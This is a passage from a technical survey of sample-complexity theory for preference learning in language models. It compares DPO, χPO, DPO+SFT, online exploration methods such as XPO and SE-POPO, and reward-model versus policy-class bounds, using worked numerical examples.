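where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed reward gaps. The coefficient C_r compares two errors for each reward function in the class: its average error on the comparator's responses and its root-mean-square error on the data. C_r is the largest such ratio. It can be far smaller than a ratio of probabilities, since it counts only the mistakes that members of the class can make.

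The drawback is computational, because the learner has to search over policies and, for each policy, over all plausible reward functions. Zhan and colleagues say this step is hard in general and suggest an approximation for practical use.

### One changed line in DPO

χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, builds pessimism into DPO's training loss. Write z for the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). In DPO a policy implies the reward β log z, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In χPO it implies

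β (z + log z),

again up to such a term. The only other change to DPO's loss is that χPO truncates the implied reward differences to between −2R_max and 2R_max.

The extra z comes from the χ²-divergence, which χPO adds to DPO's KL penalty. Huang and colleagues define this divergence as half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. It equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so adding it directly penalizes poor coverage. When a penalty is the average of a convex function f(z) and f meets a technical condition, the best policy satisfies r = β f′(z) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For χPO, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z log z, so f′(z) = z + log z. The KL term is still needed because the χ² penalty alone can make a response's probability exactly zero, where this equation fails. The weight on the KL term can be arbitrarily small.

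With the KL penalty alone, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R_max/β). Adding the χ² term lowers this limit to 1 + R_max/β. At R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit drops from about 22,000 to 11.

### The guarantee

The theorem needs two assumptions besides Bradley-Terry labels. The first is realizability, which means that the policy class Π contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. The second is that no policy in Π implies a reward difference larger than V_max between two responses to the same prompt.

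Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against every comparator at once is at most a constant times

V_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + β · C + (1/β) · V_max² · exp(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. A developer who has a particular comparator in mind can choose β so that the whole expression shrinks to the order of its first term:

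V_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

This choice requires knowing C. A developer who does not know it can set β in proportion to 1/√n, but the regret bound then grows with C rather than √C, which makes it 100 times as large for a comparator with C = 10,000. The reference policy is itself a comparator with C = 1, so the theorem also limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the starting model.

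The assumption about V_max implies that no policy in Π raises a response's probability by more than a factor of about V_max/β, which is a form of all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the optimal policy under their penalty obeys this limit, with V_max = 2R_max. One could therefore delete every policy that violates the limit without losing the optimal one, although checking all pairs of responses may be impractical. In DPO, the same deletion could remove the learner's target, the KL-optimal policy, because it may raise a response's probability by a factor of exp(R_max/β).

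### How the proof works

The proof starts from the reward function r̂ that the learned policy implies. The likelihood bound keeps ε², the mean squared error of r̂ on reward differences over pairs from the reference policy, below a multiple of log(|Π|/δ)/n. The size of the class enters the proof only through this bound.

Next comes the transfer to another policy π. Let e be the error on one pair, and let π choose the first response of the pair. Averaging |e| over π's responses is the same as averaging z·|e| over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the root mean square of z times the root mean square of e. The average of z² under the reference policy equals the average of z under π, which is C(π). Hence

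average of |e| under π ≤ √C(π) · ε.

The likelihood bound covers only truncated differences, and undoing the truncation costs a factor k = 2V_max/R_max.

Applying the transfer to both the comparator and the learned policy bounds the regret by kε(√C + √Ĉ), where Ĉ = C(π̂). This would be an all-policy guarantee, because Ĉ depends on the learned policy and could be as large as any coefficient in the class.

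The penalty removes Ĉ. The learned policy maximizes its own implied reward r̂ minus the penalty, so the comparator cannot do better by that measure. Rearranging this fact gives

regret ≤ kε√C + βC + kε√Ĉ − (β/2)Ĉ.

The error from the learned policy grows as the square root of Ĉ, while the penalty grows in proportion to Ĉ, so their difference is at most k²ε²/(2β), whichever policy the learner picks. This bound is the theorem's overoptimization term, and it shrinks as β grows. The term βC is the bias from holding the policy close to the reference, and it grows with β. The tuned β balances the two terms. A KL penalty cannot bound the difference this way in general, because it may grow only logarithmically with Ĉ.

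### Two reward functions and a rare response

An example by Huang and colleagues shows that a small class can help little when coverage is poor. The example has one prompt with four possible responses, and the reward class contains two functions, r₁ and r₂, of which r₁ is the true reward function.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward under r₁ | Reward under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
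| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The two functions differ only on a₁ and a₂. A dataset of n comparisons contains 2n sampled responses, and the probability that none of them is a₁ or a₂ is (1 − 1/n)²ⁿ, or about 13.5% for large n. In that case both functions give every label the same probability, so maximum likelihood ends in a tie and the learner may return r₂. This can happen even though log(|R|/δ) is only 3.7 at δ = 0.05.

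No method can reliably find a₁ under these conditions, because a₁ has a coverage coefficient of 2n. The response a₀ has a coefficient of 2, and a learner should be able to match a₀'s reward of 1/2. The table shows the results at n = 10,000 when the learner has wrongly chosen r₂.

| Method | β | Probability of a₀ | Probability of a₂ | Regret against a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
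| DPO | 0.054 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.109 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| χPO | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The second row has β = 1/(2 log n). At this value or below, DPO's regret stays at about 1/4 or more for every n. A policy that splits its responses evenly between a₀ and a₂ has a coverage coefficient of 5,000 but a KL divergence of only 4.6, so the KL penalty on it is small when β is small. χPO with β = 1/√n has a regret of about 1/(8√n).

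When β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the preferred ones. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses in practice.

As the third row shows, DPO's regret also falls as 1/√n here if β is raised to 1/log n. To make a larger β fail too, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a₀ is better than the other responses by only log 2/(2 log n). A β large enough to avoid high regret on the first prompt keeps DPO too close to the reference policy on the second. They prove that DPO's regret is then at least a constant divided by log n, so halving it can require squaring the number of comparisons. At n = 1,000,000, DPO's regret is about 0.0057 even with the best β, compared with 0.00006 for χPO with β = 1/√n.

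The failure depends on an unlucky dataset and an unlucky tie. The reference policy also changes with n, so the two informative responses become rarer as the dataset grows. With a fixed reference policy, DPO would eventually learn the difference. For example, if a₁ has probability 1/2,000, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains it about 100 times.

The older pessimistic method of Zhan and colleagues does even better than χPO on the one-prompt example. When r₁ and r₂ both remain plausible, no policy has a higher worst-case reward than a₀, which earns 1/2 under either. The method therefore has no regret against a₀.

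### Putting numbers into the constants

Theorem F.1 of Huang and colleagues gives the guarantee with explicit constants. For the tuned β, the regret is at most

68 · V_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, a comparator with C = 2, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and a target regret of 0.1, a sufficient number of comparisons is the product of six factors.

| Factor | Value |
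|---|---|
| 68² | 4,624 |
| V_max² | 4 |
| exp(4R_max) | 54.6 |
| C | 2 |
| log(\|Π\|/δ) | 16.8 |
| 1/0.1² | 100 |

The product is about 3.4 billion. At the stated β, the theorem's three terms add up to a constant of about 96, not 68, which raises the requirement to 6.8 billion. A β about a third as large lowers the requirement to 4.4 billion.

Most of the total comes from slack in the proof, so these figures should not be read as recommended dataset sizes. With the constant 68, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1, only after 34 million comparisons. If every policy in the class implies reward differences between −R_max and R_max, as happens when the class comes from reward functions with values between 0 and R_max, then truncation is unnecessary, the factor k disappears, and the direct conversion from Hellinger distance to rewards replaces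 the looser one in the likelihood bound. With these two changes and the best β, the same argument requires about one million comparisons for the same regret.

The theorem is more informative about scaling. Doubling C doubles the required number of comparisons, and squaring the size of the class increases it by less than a factor of two. A comparator with C = 17,000, like the 200-token policy above, would need 8,500 times as many comparisons as one with C = 2.

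Huang and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters to write summaries. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
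| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO, the two methods perform about equally. Under a weak penalty, DPO collapses and χPO does not, as the theory predicts. Training with the plain formula was sometimes unstable, so the experiment used z^α + γ log z instead, with α and γ chosen by a small search. DPO has no such settings, so the comparison slightly favors χPO. The guarantee has a slower rate when α is below 1.

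### Adding an imitation loss

A simpler remedy is to keep DPO's loss and add a second one that rewards the policy for imitating good responses, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses and a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c, even if c is the worst of the three. The imitation loss moves that remaining probability to a.

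The theory starts from a pessimistic method that chooses the best policy against an adversarial reward function, which is selected to fit the labels well while making the policy score poorly. This method provably has regret of order 1/√n under single-policy coverage, for general reward classes. If the reward function is instead chosen first and the policy second, the best policy has a closed form, and the problem reduces to DPO plus SFT.

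Exchanging the order is valid only under a convexity condition on the reward class, which holds, for example, if the class contains every weighted average of its members. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not satisfy this condition. In their example, where the condition fails, a₁ and a₂ have the same reference probability, so the imitation loss is the same for r₁ and r₂, and DPO+SFT ends in the same tie as DPO. If the class also contained the average of r₁ and r₂, that average would minimize the combined loss at small β, and the resulting policy would almost always give a₀.

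The objection is to the proof, and the method may still work well. Liu and colleagues report that it beat DPO with two base models on standard chat benchmarks. But the guarantee does not explain that success unless the networks behave as if their reward class were convex.

### Whether the coverage term can be smaller

For a fixed dataset, the dependence on coverage is largely unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that, once n is large, every method has regret of order at least √((C − 1)/n) on some problems, where C bounds how much more probable any response is under the comparator than in the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives another lower bound, with explicit dependence on coverage and dimension, for all methods that learn from a fixed dataset, including DPO. If a different language model produced the responses, that model's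 coverage is the relevant one.

Without the Bradley-Terry model, good coverage of the comparator is not enough. When preferences can form cycles, a natural goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against other policies. Huang and colleagues construct two preference models for which such a policy exists with coverage of at most 2. Yet for every sample size n, any learner falls short of the goal by at least 1/8 on average on one of the two models, even if it knows that one of them is correct. To know whether a policy wins against all others, the learner also needs data on that policy's opponents.

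Some newer results improve the coverage term in special settings. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a 2025 method for tasks with many steps in which the learner sees only the final outcome. The method's sample complexity depends on how well the data cover single states and actions, which can be much better than their coverage of whole sequences. This improves little for language models in the usual formulation, where the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, because covering the last state and action then means covering the whole response.

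Other work improves the dependence on the target error ε. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that on the order of 1/ε comparisons suffice, instead of 1/ε², even without pessimism, when the learner treats its fitted preference model as correct. The result still depends on coverage, and the error is measured in reward minus the KL penalty, not in reward alone. DPO's target policy is optimal by that measure, so the bias that hurt DPO in the two-prompt example does not count as an error.

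## Collecting comparisons during training

A fixed dataset contains little information about responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Developers can instead collect comparisons during training. In each round, the current policy responds to some prompts, raters compare the responses, and the learner refits the policy to all the labels collected so far. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that the developers of Claude and of the Llama models have used this approach.

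The comparisons are then no longer independent, because the labels from the first 49 rounds influence which responses the raters see in round 50. Multiplying expected values in the proof of the likelihood bound relied on independence, so that step needs a replacement.

### The likelihood argument without independence

Whatever the learner did earlier, the label in round i still follows the true distribution p* once the prompt and the two responses are given. Fix a candidate p and let W_t(p) be the product of square-root likelihood ratios from the earlier proof, taken over the first t rounds. Given everything before round i, the expected value of the i-th factor is still 1 − Dᵢ²(p)/2, where Dᵢ²(p) averages the squared Hellinger distance over the pairs that the learner might collect in round i. Dividing each factor by its expected value gives

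M_t(p) = W_t(p) / ∏ (1 − Dᵢ²(p)/2).

Every factor of this new product has expected value 1 given the past, so the expected value of M_t(p), given the first t − 1 rounds, is M_{t−1}(p). A sequence with this property is a martingale. This one starts at 1, so its expected value stays 1, and Markov's inequality and the union bound work as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every p in the class satisfies

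Σ Dᵢ²(p) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) + log-likelihood of p* − log-likelihood of p.

For the maximum likelihood estimate, the difference of log-likelihoods is at most zero. Dividing by t then gives the same bound as for independent data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove the bound this way in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

The developer who kept reusing held-out data needed a much larger sample to allow for adaptive choices, because the candidates depended on that data. Here the candidates are fixed, and earlier labels affect only which pairs the raters see next. But the bound covers only the kinds of pairs the learner has already collected, and the next policy may give very different responses.

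### What the rounds add

The learner refits after every round, so the bound has to hold in all T rounds. The simplest solution is another union bound, which allows each round a failure probability of δ/T and turns log(|Π|/δ) into log(|Π|T/δ). With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the logarithm rises from 16.8 to 26.0.

The likelihood bound does not need the extra term. If we stop the martingale in the first round in which it reaches a level k, its expected value is still 1, so the probability of ever reaching k is at most 1/k. This is Ville's inequality, and it gives the same bound for all rounds together as for a single round. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality of this kind, and its likelihood bound has log(|R|/δ) for every round at once. Xie and colleagues apply their inequality to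 one round at a time and then take the union bound. They also use a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, which covers a single round, to control a second random quantity, the exploration bonus described below.

### Two responses, exponentially many rounds

The simplest online method, online DPO, samples both responses from the current policy and refits with the usual DPO loss. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because the learner tries a new response only if the policy produces it. They score a policy by its average reward minus the KL penalty with weight β. Their Proposition 2.1 shows that online DPO can do badly even with a single prompt and two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy from the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best policy.

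That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 134,000 at β = 0.01, and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

To see why, let response a have reward 1 and response b reward 0, with β = 0.01. Suppose the reference policy gives a with probability exp(−12.5), about once in 268,000 responses. A policy that always gives a has a value of 0.875 after the KL penalty, while the reference policy has a value near 0. Until a appears, every comparison is between b and b. Every policy assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome of such a comparison, so all policies have the same DPO loss, and a learner that keeps the reference policy in a tie makes no progress. After 134,000 rounds, the probability that a has never appeared is still 37%.

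The policy class in this example can consist of only the reference policy and the optimal one, so a small class does not help here either.

### An exploration bonus

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, makes two changes to online DPO. It takes one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and it adds a bonus to the loss. After t rounds the learner picks the policy in Π that minimizes

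DPO loss + α · Σ log π(bᵢ|xᵢ),

where bᵢ is the response that the reference policy gave in round i and α sets the strength of the bonus. The sum is lower for policies that make the reference policy's responses less likely, so the bonus pushes the learner toward responses it has not yet seen.

In the two-response example, the first round compares b with b, which leaves the DPO losses tied, and the bonus favors the policy that gives a. Raters therefore compare a with b from the second round on. After 129 such comparisons, the likelihood bound guarantees with 95% probability that the optimal policy fits the labels better than the reference policy. If a were no better than b, the raters would split evenly, and for small enough α the DPO loss would outweigh the bonus.

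The bonus makes XPO optimistic. DPO's formula for the reward that a policy implies includes a term that depends only on the prompt, V(x), which is the highest value (reward minus penalty) that any policy can reach on that prompt. A policy that assigns low probability to the reference policy's usual responses therefore implies a high V(x), meaning that much better responses exist. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO prefers the one with the highest implied value. Pessimistic methods for fixed datasets do the opposite because they can't correct an overestimate, whereas an online learner can try the response and have raters judge it.

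The main theorem assumes that Π contains the optimal policy for the penalized reward and that β|log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))| never exceeds V_max. With a suitable α, the best policy from the T rounds is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, worse than the optimal one by at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

The coverability coefficient C_cov replaces the reference policy's coverage. It is the smallest value, over all data-collecting policies μ, of the largest ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x) over all policies π in Π and all responses. The learner does not need to know μ. With two responses, C_cov is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one, because μ can give each response half the time.

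The proof has to bound the error on the current policy's responses using the error on past responses. These errors can differ greatly if the current policy gives responses that earlier policies rarely gave. But those responses then become part of the data, so the total effect of these rare responses over T rounds is at most a constant multiple of C_cov · log T. This accounts for one of the two factors of log T outside the class-size logarithm. Together, the two factors can be much larger than that logarithm. For a million policies and a million rounds, log²T is 191, while log(|Π|T/δ) is about 31.

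The number of rounds can also depend on class size through C_cov. If Π consists of 1,000 policies that each give a different response, C_cov is 1,000, since no μ can give every response more than a thousandth of the time. C_cov never exceeds |Π|, because μ can pick a policy from Π at random. In the worst case, the guarantee therefore requires a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as |Π| log|Π|. The logarithm comes from judging many policies on shared data, and the factor of |Π| comes from trying out responses that only one policy gives.

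Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using three rounds with a large batch of comparisons in each. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.3% without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2 with the bonus and 24.9 without it. They warn that retraining with a different random seed can change win rates by three or four points, so these gains could be noise.

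### Stronger opponents

XPO's theorem still contains exp(2R_max), and Chen and colleagues trace this factor to the choice of opponent. Suppose the best response has reward 10, the current policy's response 9, and the reference policy's response 0. Against the reference policy's response, the best response wins 99.995% of the time and the current one 99.988%. Detecting that difference would take a very large number of labels. Against an opponent with reward 9, the win rates are 73% and 50%, a difference nearly 3,000 times as large.

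Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent as training goes on. It runs in about R_max phases. Within each phase, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed opponent. The policy produced by one phase becomes the opponent in the next. The bonus rewards a high predicted win rate against the opponent.

Within a phase the analysis measures the shortfall in win rate, compared with the best policy against the same opponent. Likelihood controls errors in probabilities directly, so no exponential factor appears. If preference probabilities are linear in d known features, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most a constant times

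√( d · T · log(T/d) · log(|R|/δ) ) + β · T · C_KL,

where C_KL is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. A small β makes the last term negligible. An appendix replaces the linear assumption with a more general complexity measure.

To convert win rates back into rewards, Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most one unit, the gap between its reward and the best response's is at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in win rate. The lemma does not cover responses that lead by more than one unit, but in that case the policy has already improved by a full unit.

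The phases build on this. At the start, the opponent's response is at most R_max worse than the best. After each phase the limit falls by one unit on all but a small fraction of prompts. Once the opponent is within one unit of the best on most prompts, no response can lead it by more than one unit there. The lemma then applies, and one last phase gives a policy with regret at most ε. The total number of comparisons is of order

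d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The regret bound for the last phase grows as R_max³, which becomes R_max⁶ when one solves for the number of comparisons, and the number of phases contributes the seventh power.

Each phase's guarantee can fail, and the argument requires all of them to hold. Chen and colleagues divide δ equally, so that each phase may fail with probability δ/⌈R_max⌉, where ⌈R_max⌉ is R_max rounded up. By the union bound, the probability that any phase fails is at most δ. Each phase depends on the one before, but its guarantee still applies because the opponent is fixed by the time the phase begins and the labels are new. With R_max = 10, a million reward models and δ = 0.05, each phase must succeed with probability 99.5% instead of 95%. This raises the logarithm from 16.8 to 19.1, so each phase needs about 14% more comparisons, a small increase next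 to the tenfold one from running ten phases instead of one.

SE-POPO's theorem implies a factor of R_max⁷ in the number of comparisons, a large improvement on the exp(4R_max) implied by XPO's theorem. At R_max = 10, the factors are about 10 million for SE-POPO and 2 × 10¹⁷ for XPO. But much of XPO's exponent comes from its proof. If every policy in the class implies reward differences between −R_max and R_max, converting Hellinger distance directly to rewards reduces XPO's factor to roughly exp(R_max). That is only about 22,000 at R_max = 10, and it stays below R_max⁷ until R_max is about 21. SE-POPO's theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but not that the algorithm needs fewer comparisons at moderate reward ranges.

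The exploration bonus can also reintroduce an exponential factor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) computes a bonus from past comparisons that is larger for pairs whose features differ from those the raters have already compared. Its confidence bound for reward differences holds in all rounds at once, but the bound's width scales with the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope, so it grows exponentially with the largest reward gap the model allows.

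Researchers disagree about where the second response should come from. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small. Chen and colleagues object to using the reference policy, which did slightly worse in their experiment with iterative DPO. After three iterations, the trained model beat the initial one 89.4% of the time when the initial model supplied the second response, and 91.2% when the current policy supplied both. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves lower bounds showing that the sampling rules of existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently. It proposes an alternative whose regret is polynomial in all the model's parameters, though only for problems without prompts.

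In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for iterative DPO. They chose the bonus strengths for SE-POPO and XPO by performance on AlpacaEval, which favors both methods over DPO. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other. The implementation updated the opponent at every iteration, so the experiment did not test the long phases that the theorem relies on.

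### How coverage improves without a bonus

Online DPO often works well in practice despite Proposition 2.1. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains this by tracking coverage from batch to batch. It studies policies that reweight the reference policy using d features, with weights set by a parameter vector θ. The learner collects n comparisons from the current policy, refits with DPO, and repeats this K times.

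Let r be the distance between the current parameters and the target policy's, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within that distance. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the two policies. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most exp(2r). The squared error after the next batch is at most a multiple of C(r)/n, so a smaller error now improves coverage, which lowers the bound on the next error.

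The numerical example below uses C(r) = exp(2r) and a starting distance of 5, with each batch just large enough for the first one to reduce the error bound to 1. The bounds ignore changes in the logarithmic factor.

| Batches collected | Error bound, each batch from the current policy | Error bound, all batches from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 0.58 |

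Lowering the bound to 0.0069 with comparisons from the initial policy alone would take about 7,000 times as many comparisons as the three batches contain in total.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the squared error after K batches. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), where R is the largest possible initial distance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error is at most the larger of a term of order log(Kn/δ)/n and a term that shrinks exponentially in K. The first term grows only logarithmically with K. It is not multiplied by the initial coverage, whereas the corresponding term for any method that uses a fixed dataset must be. If rewards are bounded, reaching error ε takes on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons with a fixed dataset. With fresh batches, it takes the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε), up to logarithmic factors.

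This is consistent with Proposition 2.1, because the first batch must still be at least of order C(R). If the reference policy almost never gives the good response, C(R) is exponentially large, and the learner needs a bonus or some other source of responses. One such source is a set of prompts and responses that the developer selects before training to cover all the features. If half of each batch comes from this set, the dependence on initial coverage disappears and two batches are enough. The method requires solving an optimization problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for long texts.

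The paper's experiments fit the theory. On a summarization task, DPO with a fixed dataset stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while on-policy DPO kept improving. Some of this advantage may come from having five times as many labels rather than from better coverage, because the on-policy learner received new labels in each of five iterations, while the other learner made five passes over the labels from the first iteration. In a chat experiment with a Llama model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy iterations, compared with 41.3% after three passes over a fixed dataset.

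## Whether to count reward models or policies

Some of the bounds so far contain log|R|, and others contain log|Π|. Zhan and colleagues start from a class of reward models, while the guarantees for χPO and XPO start from a class of policies. All of these methods learn from comparisons, so a developer can often describe the same problem with either kind of class. The log-cardinality term is sometimes the same under both descriptions and sometimes very different.

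### One policy for each reward model

Under a KL penalty of weight β, each reward function r has exactly one best policy:

π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp( (r(x, a) − Z(x)) / β ),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. A reward class R therefore induces a policy class with at most |R| members. The induced class is smaller than R if some reward functions differ only by a constant for each prompt, because Z(x) absorbs the constant. χPO's penalty also gives each reward function one policy, with a function that grows more slowly than the exponential.

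Huang and colleagues use this fact to restate their guarantee for χPO. If R contains the true reward function and Π is the policy class that R induces, then Π contains the policy that χPO needs, and log|R| replaces log|Π| in the bound. V_max is then at most 2R_max, so it needs no separate assumption. A single value of β also makes the bound grow only as √C against every comparator, but the developer cannot compute that value because it depends on the unknown true rewards.

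DPO and χPO fit the same reward model when each uses the policy class that R induces under its own penalty. They differ only in the policy they derive from that model. Changing β changes the policies but not the fit. With ten values of β, R induces up to 10|R| policies, but these imply only |R| distinct label distributions. The likelihood bound depends on the number of label distributions, so it covers all ten values without becoming looser.

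### When RLHF and DPO give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy when the reward and policy classes match. Each policy in the class Π defines a reward function, the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the tokens of a response, and R(Π) is the set of these functions. Theorem 2.2 assumes that the reward class R equals R(Π), that training finds the exact optimum at every stage, and, to keep the proof simple, that each optimum is unique. The second stage of RLHF uses no reference policy and maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its responses. Under these assumptions, RLHF ends at the policy that a direct maximum likelihood fit would choose.

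Let π̂ be the policy from the direct fit. The reward-model fit optimizes the same objective over the same functions, so it gives r̂ = log π̂. The second stage then returns the policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r̂), which is π̂.

Theorem 2.3 adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF gives the same policy as DPO. It also assumes that Π contains the policies that fit the labels best among all possible policies, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. Both theorems hold for any dataset, even one with poor coverage, few comparisons or labels that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

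### Simpler reward models

In practice, two-stage training usually does better than DPO. Swamy and colleagues found that it still did better when they matched the conditions of the two methods as closely as they could. They trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using 92,900 human comparisons. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one extra linear layer, and learned from the same comparisons.

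They also used DPO as the optimizer for both methods. The direct method ran DPO on the human comparisons. The two-stage method sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on pairs of the top and bottom summaries. It used no additional human labels, unlike the online methods in which raters judge new responses. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts. The two-stage win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every fraction of the comparisons used. A round of two-stage training even improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

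Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations and argue that none accounts for the whole gap:

- **Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves.** The labels on these samples came from a reward model trained on the original comparisons, so they contained no new information about the raters.
- **DPO regularizes less effectively toward the reference policy.** Both methods used the same regularizer here. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.
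- **Extra samples make optimization easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely changed the win rate.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** When one model had written all the summaries and GPT-4o had labeled them, two-stage training still improved the DPO policy.
- **Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses.** They did, but they were also better at predicting held-out labels on familiar ones, and this still needs an explanation.

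Their own hypothesis is that a reward model can be simpler than the policy it induces. Suppose a prompt contains a large number and a good response gives its two prime factors. A reward model only has to multiply the factors and compare the product with the number. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to factor the number before it can write the first digit of a factor. In general, the best probability for the next token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations. DPO fits these next-token probabilities, so it has to learn the more complicated function even though its loss looks like that of a reward model.

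If training favors simple reward models, the first stage effectively searches a smaller class R_sim. The second stage is then limited to policies that are optimal for some member of R_sim, while DPO searches all of Π. By Theorem 3.1, two-stage training gives the maximum likelihood policy within the restricted set, provided that Π contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward model and R_sim contains the reward function implied by the restricted fit. If R_sim had a thousand members and Π had 10³⁰, the logarithm at δ = 0.05 would be 9.9 instead of 72, and about a seventh of the comparisons would suffice.

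Counting alone cannot justify this reduction. A reward model and a policy with the same architecture have practically the same number of possible weight settings, so the union bound gives both the same log-cardinality term, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. They point to theories of why gradient descent favors simple functions, but their theorem assumes that R_sim is given. The union bound also requires R_sim to be fixed before the data arrive.

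A testable prediction of the hypothesis is that a small reward model should be enough if judging summaries is simple. The experiments support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better.

The advantage should also disappear when the reward is as complicated as the policy. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, a round of two-stage training improved the DPO policy by only about one percentage point. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary a response reproduces in order. Judging a response then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Two-stage training did not improve the policy in this test, but a second pass of ordinary DPO improved it slightly, so the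 policy still had room to improve.

These tests support the hypothesis but do not rule out other explanations. The two-word experiment, for example, also replaced human labels with GPT-4o's. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is harder to explain. If both methods' errors shrank as 1/√n, the difference between them should roughly double when n falls to a quarter. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model may become more complicated as the data grow, and that the gap would close only with far more data than they had. This is possible, but it means the result is not evidence for a saving in sample complexity.

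### Counting dimensions instead of members

A cleaner comparison is possible when both classes have a known dimension. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features, up to normalization. The dimensions take the place of the log cardinalities. If both classes contain what they need and optimization is exact, the statistical error is of order

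√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO,

ignoring logarithms and factors that describe coverage. Both methods also pay a bias of order β times the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy. With β of order √(d_P/n), DPO's error becomes of order √(d_P/n), so the comparison comes down to d_R against d_P. With 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, DPO would need about 100 times as many comparisons if the other factors were equal.

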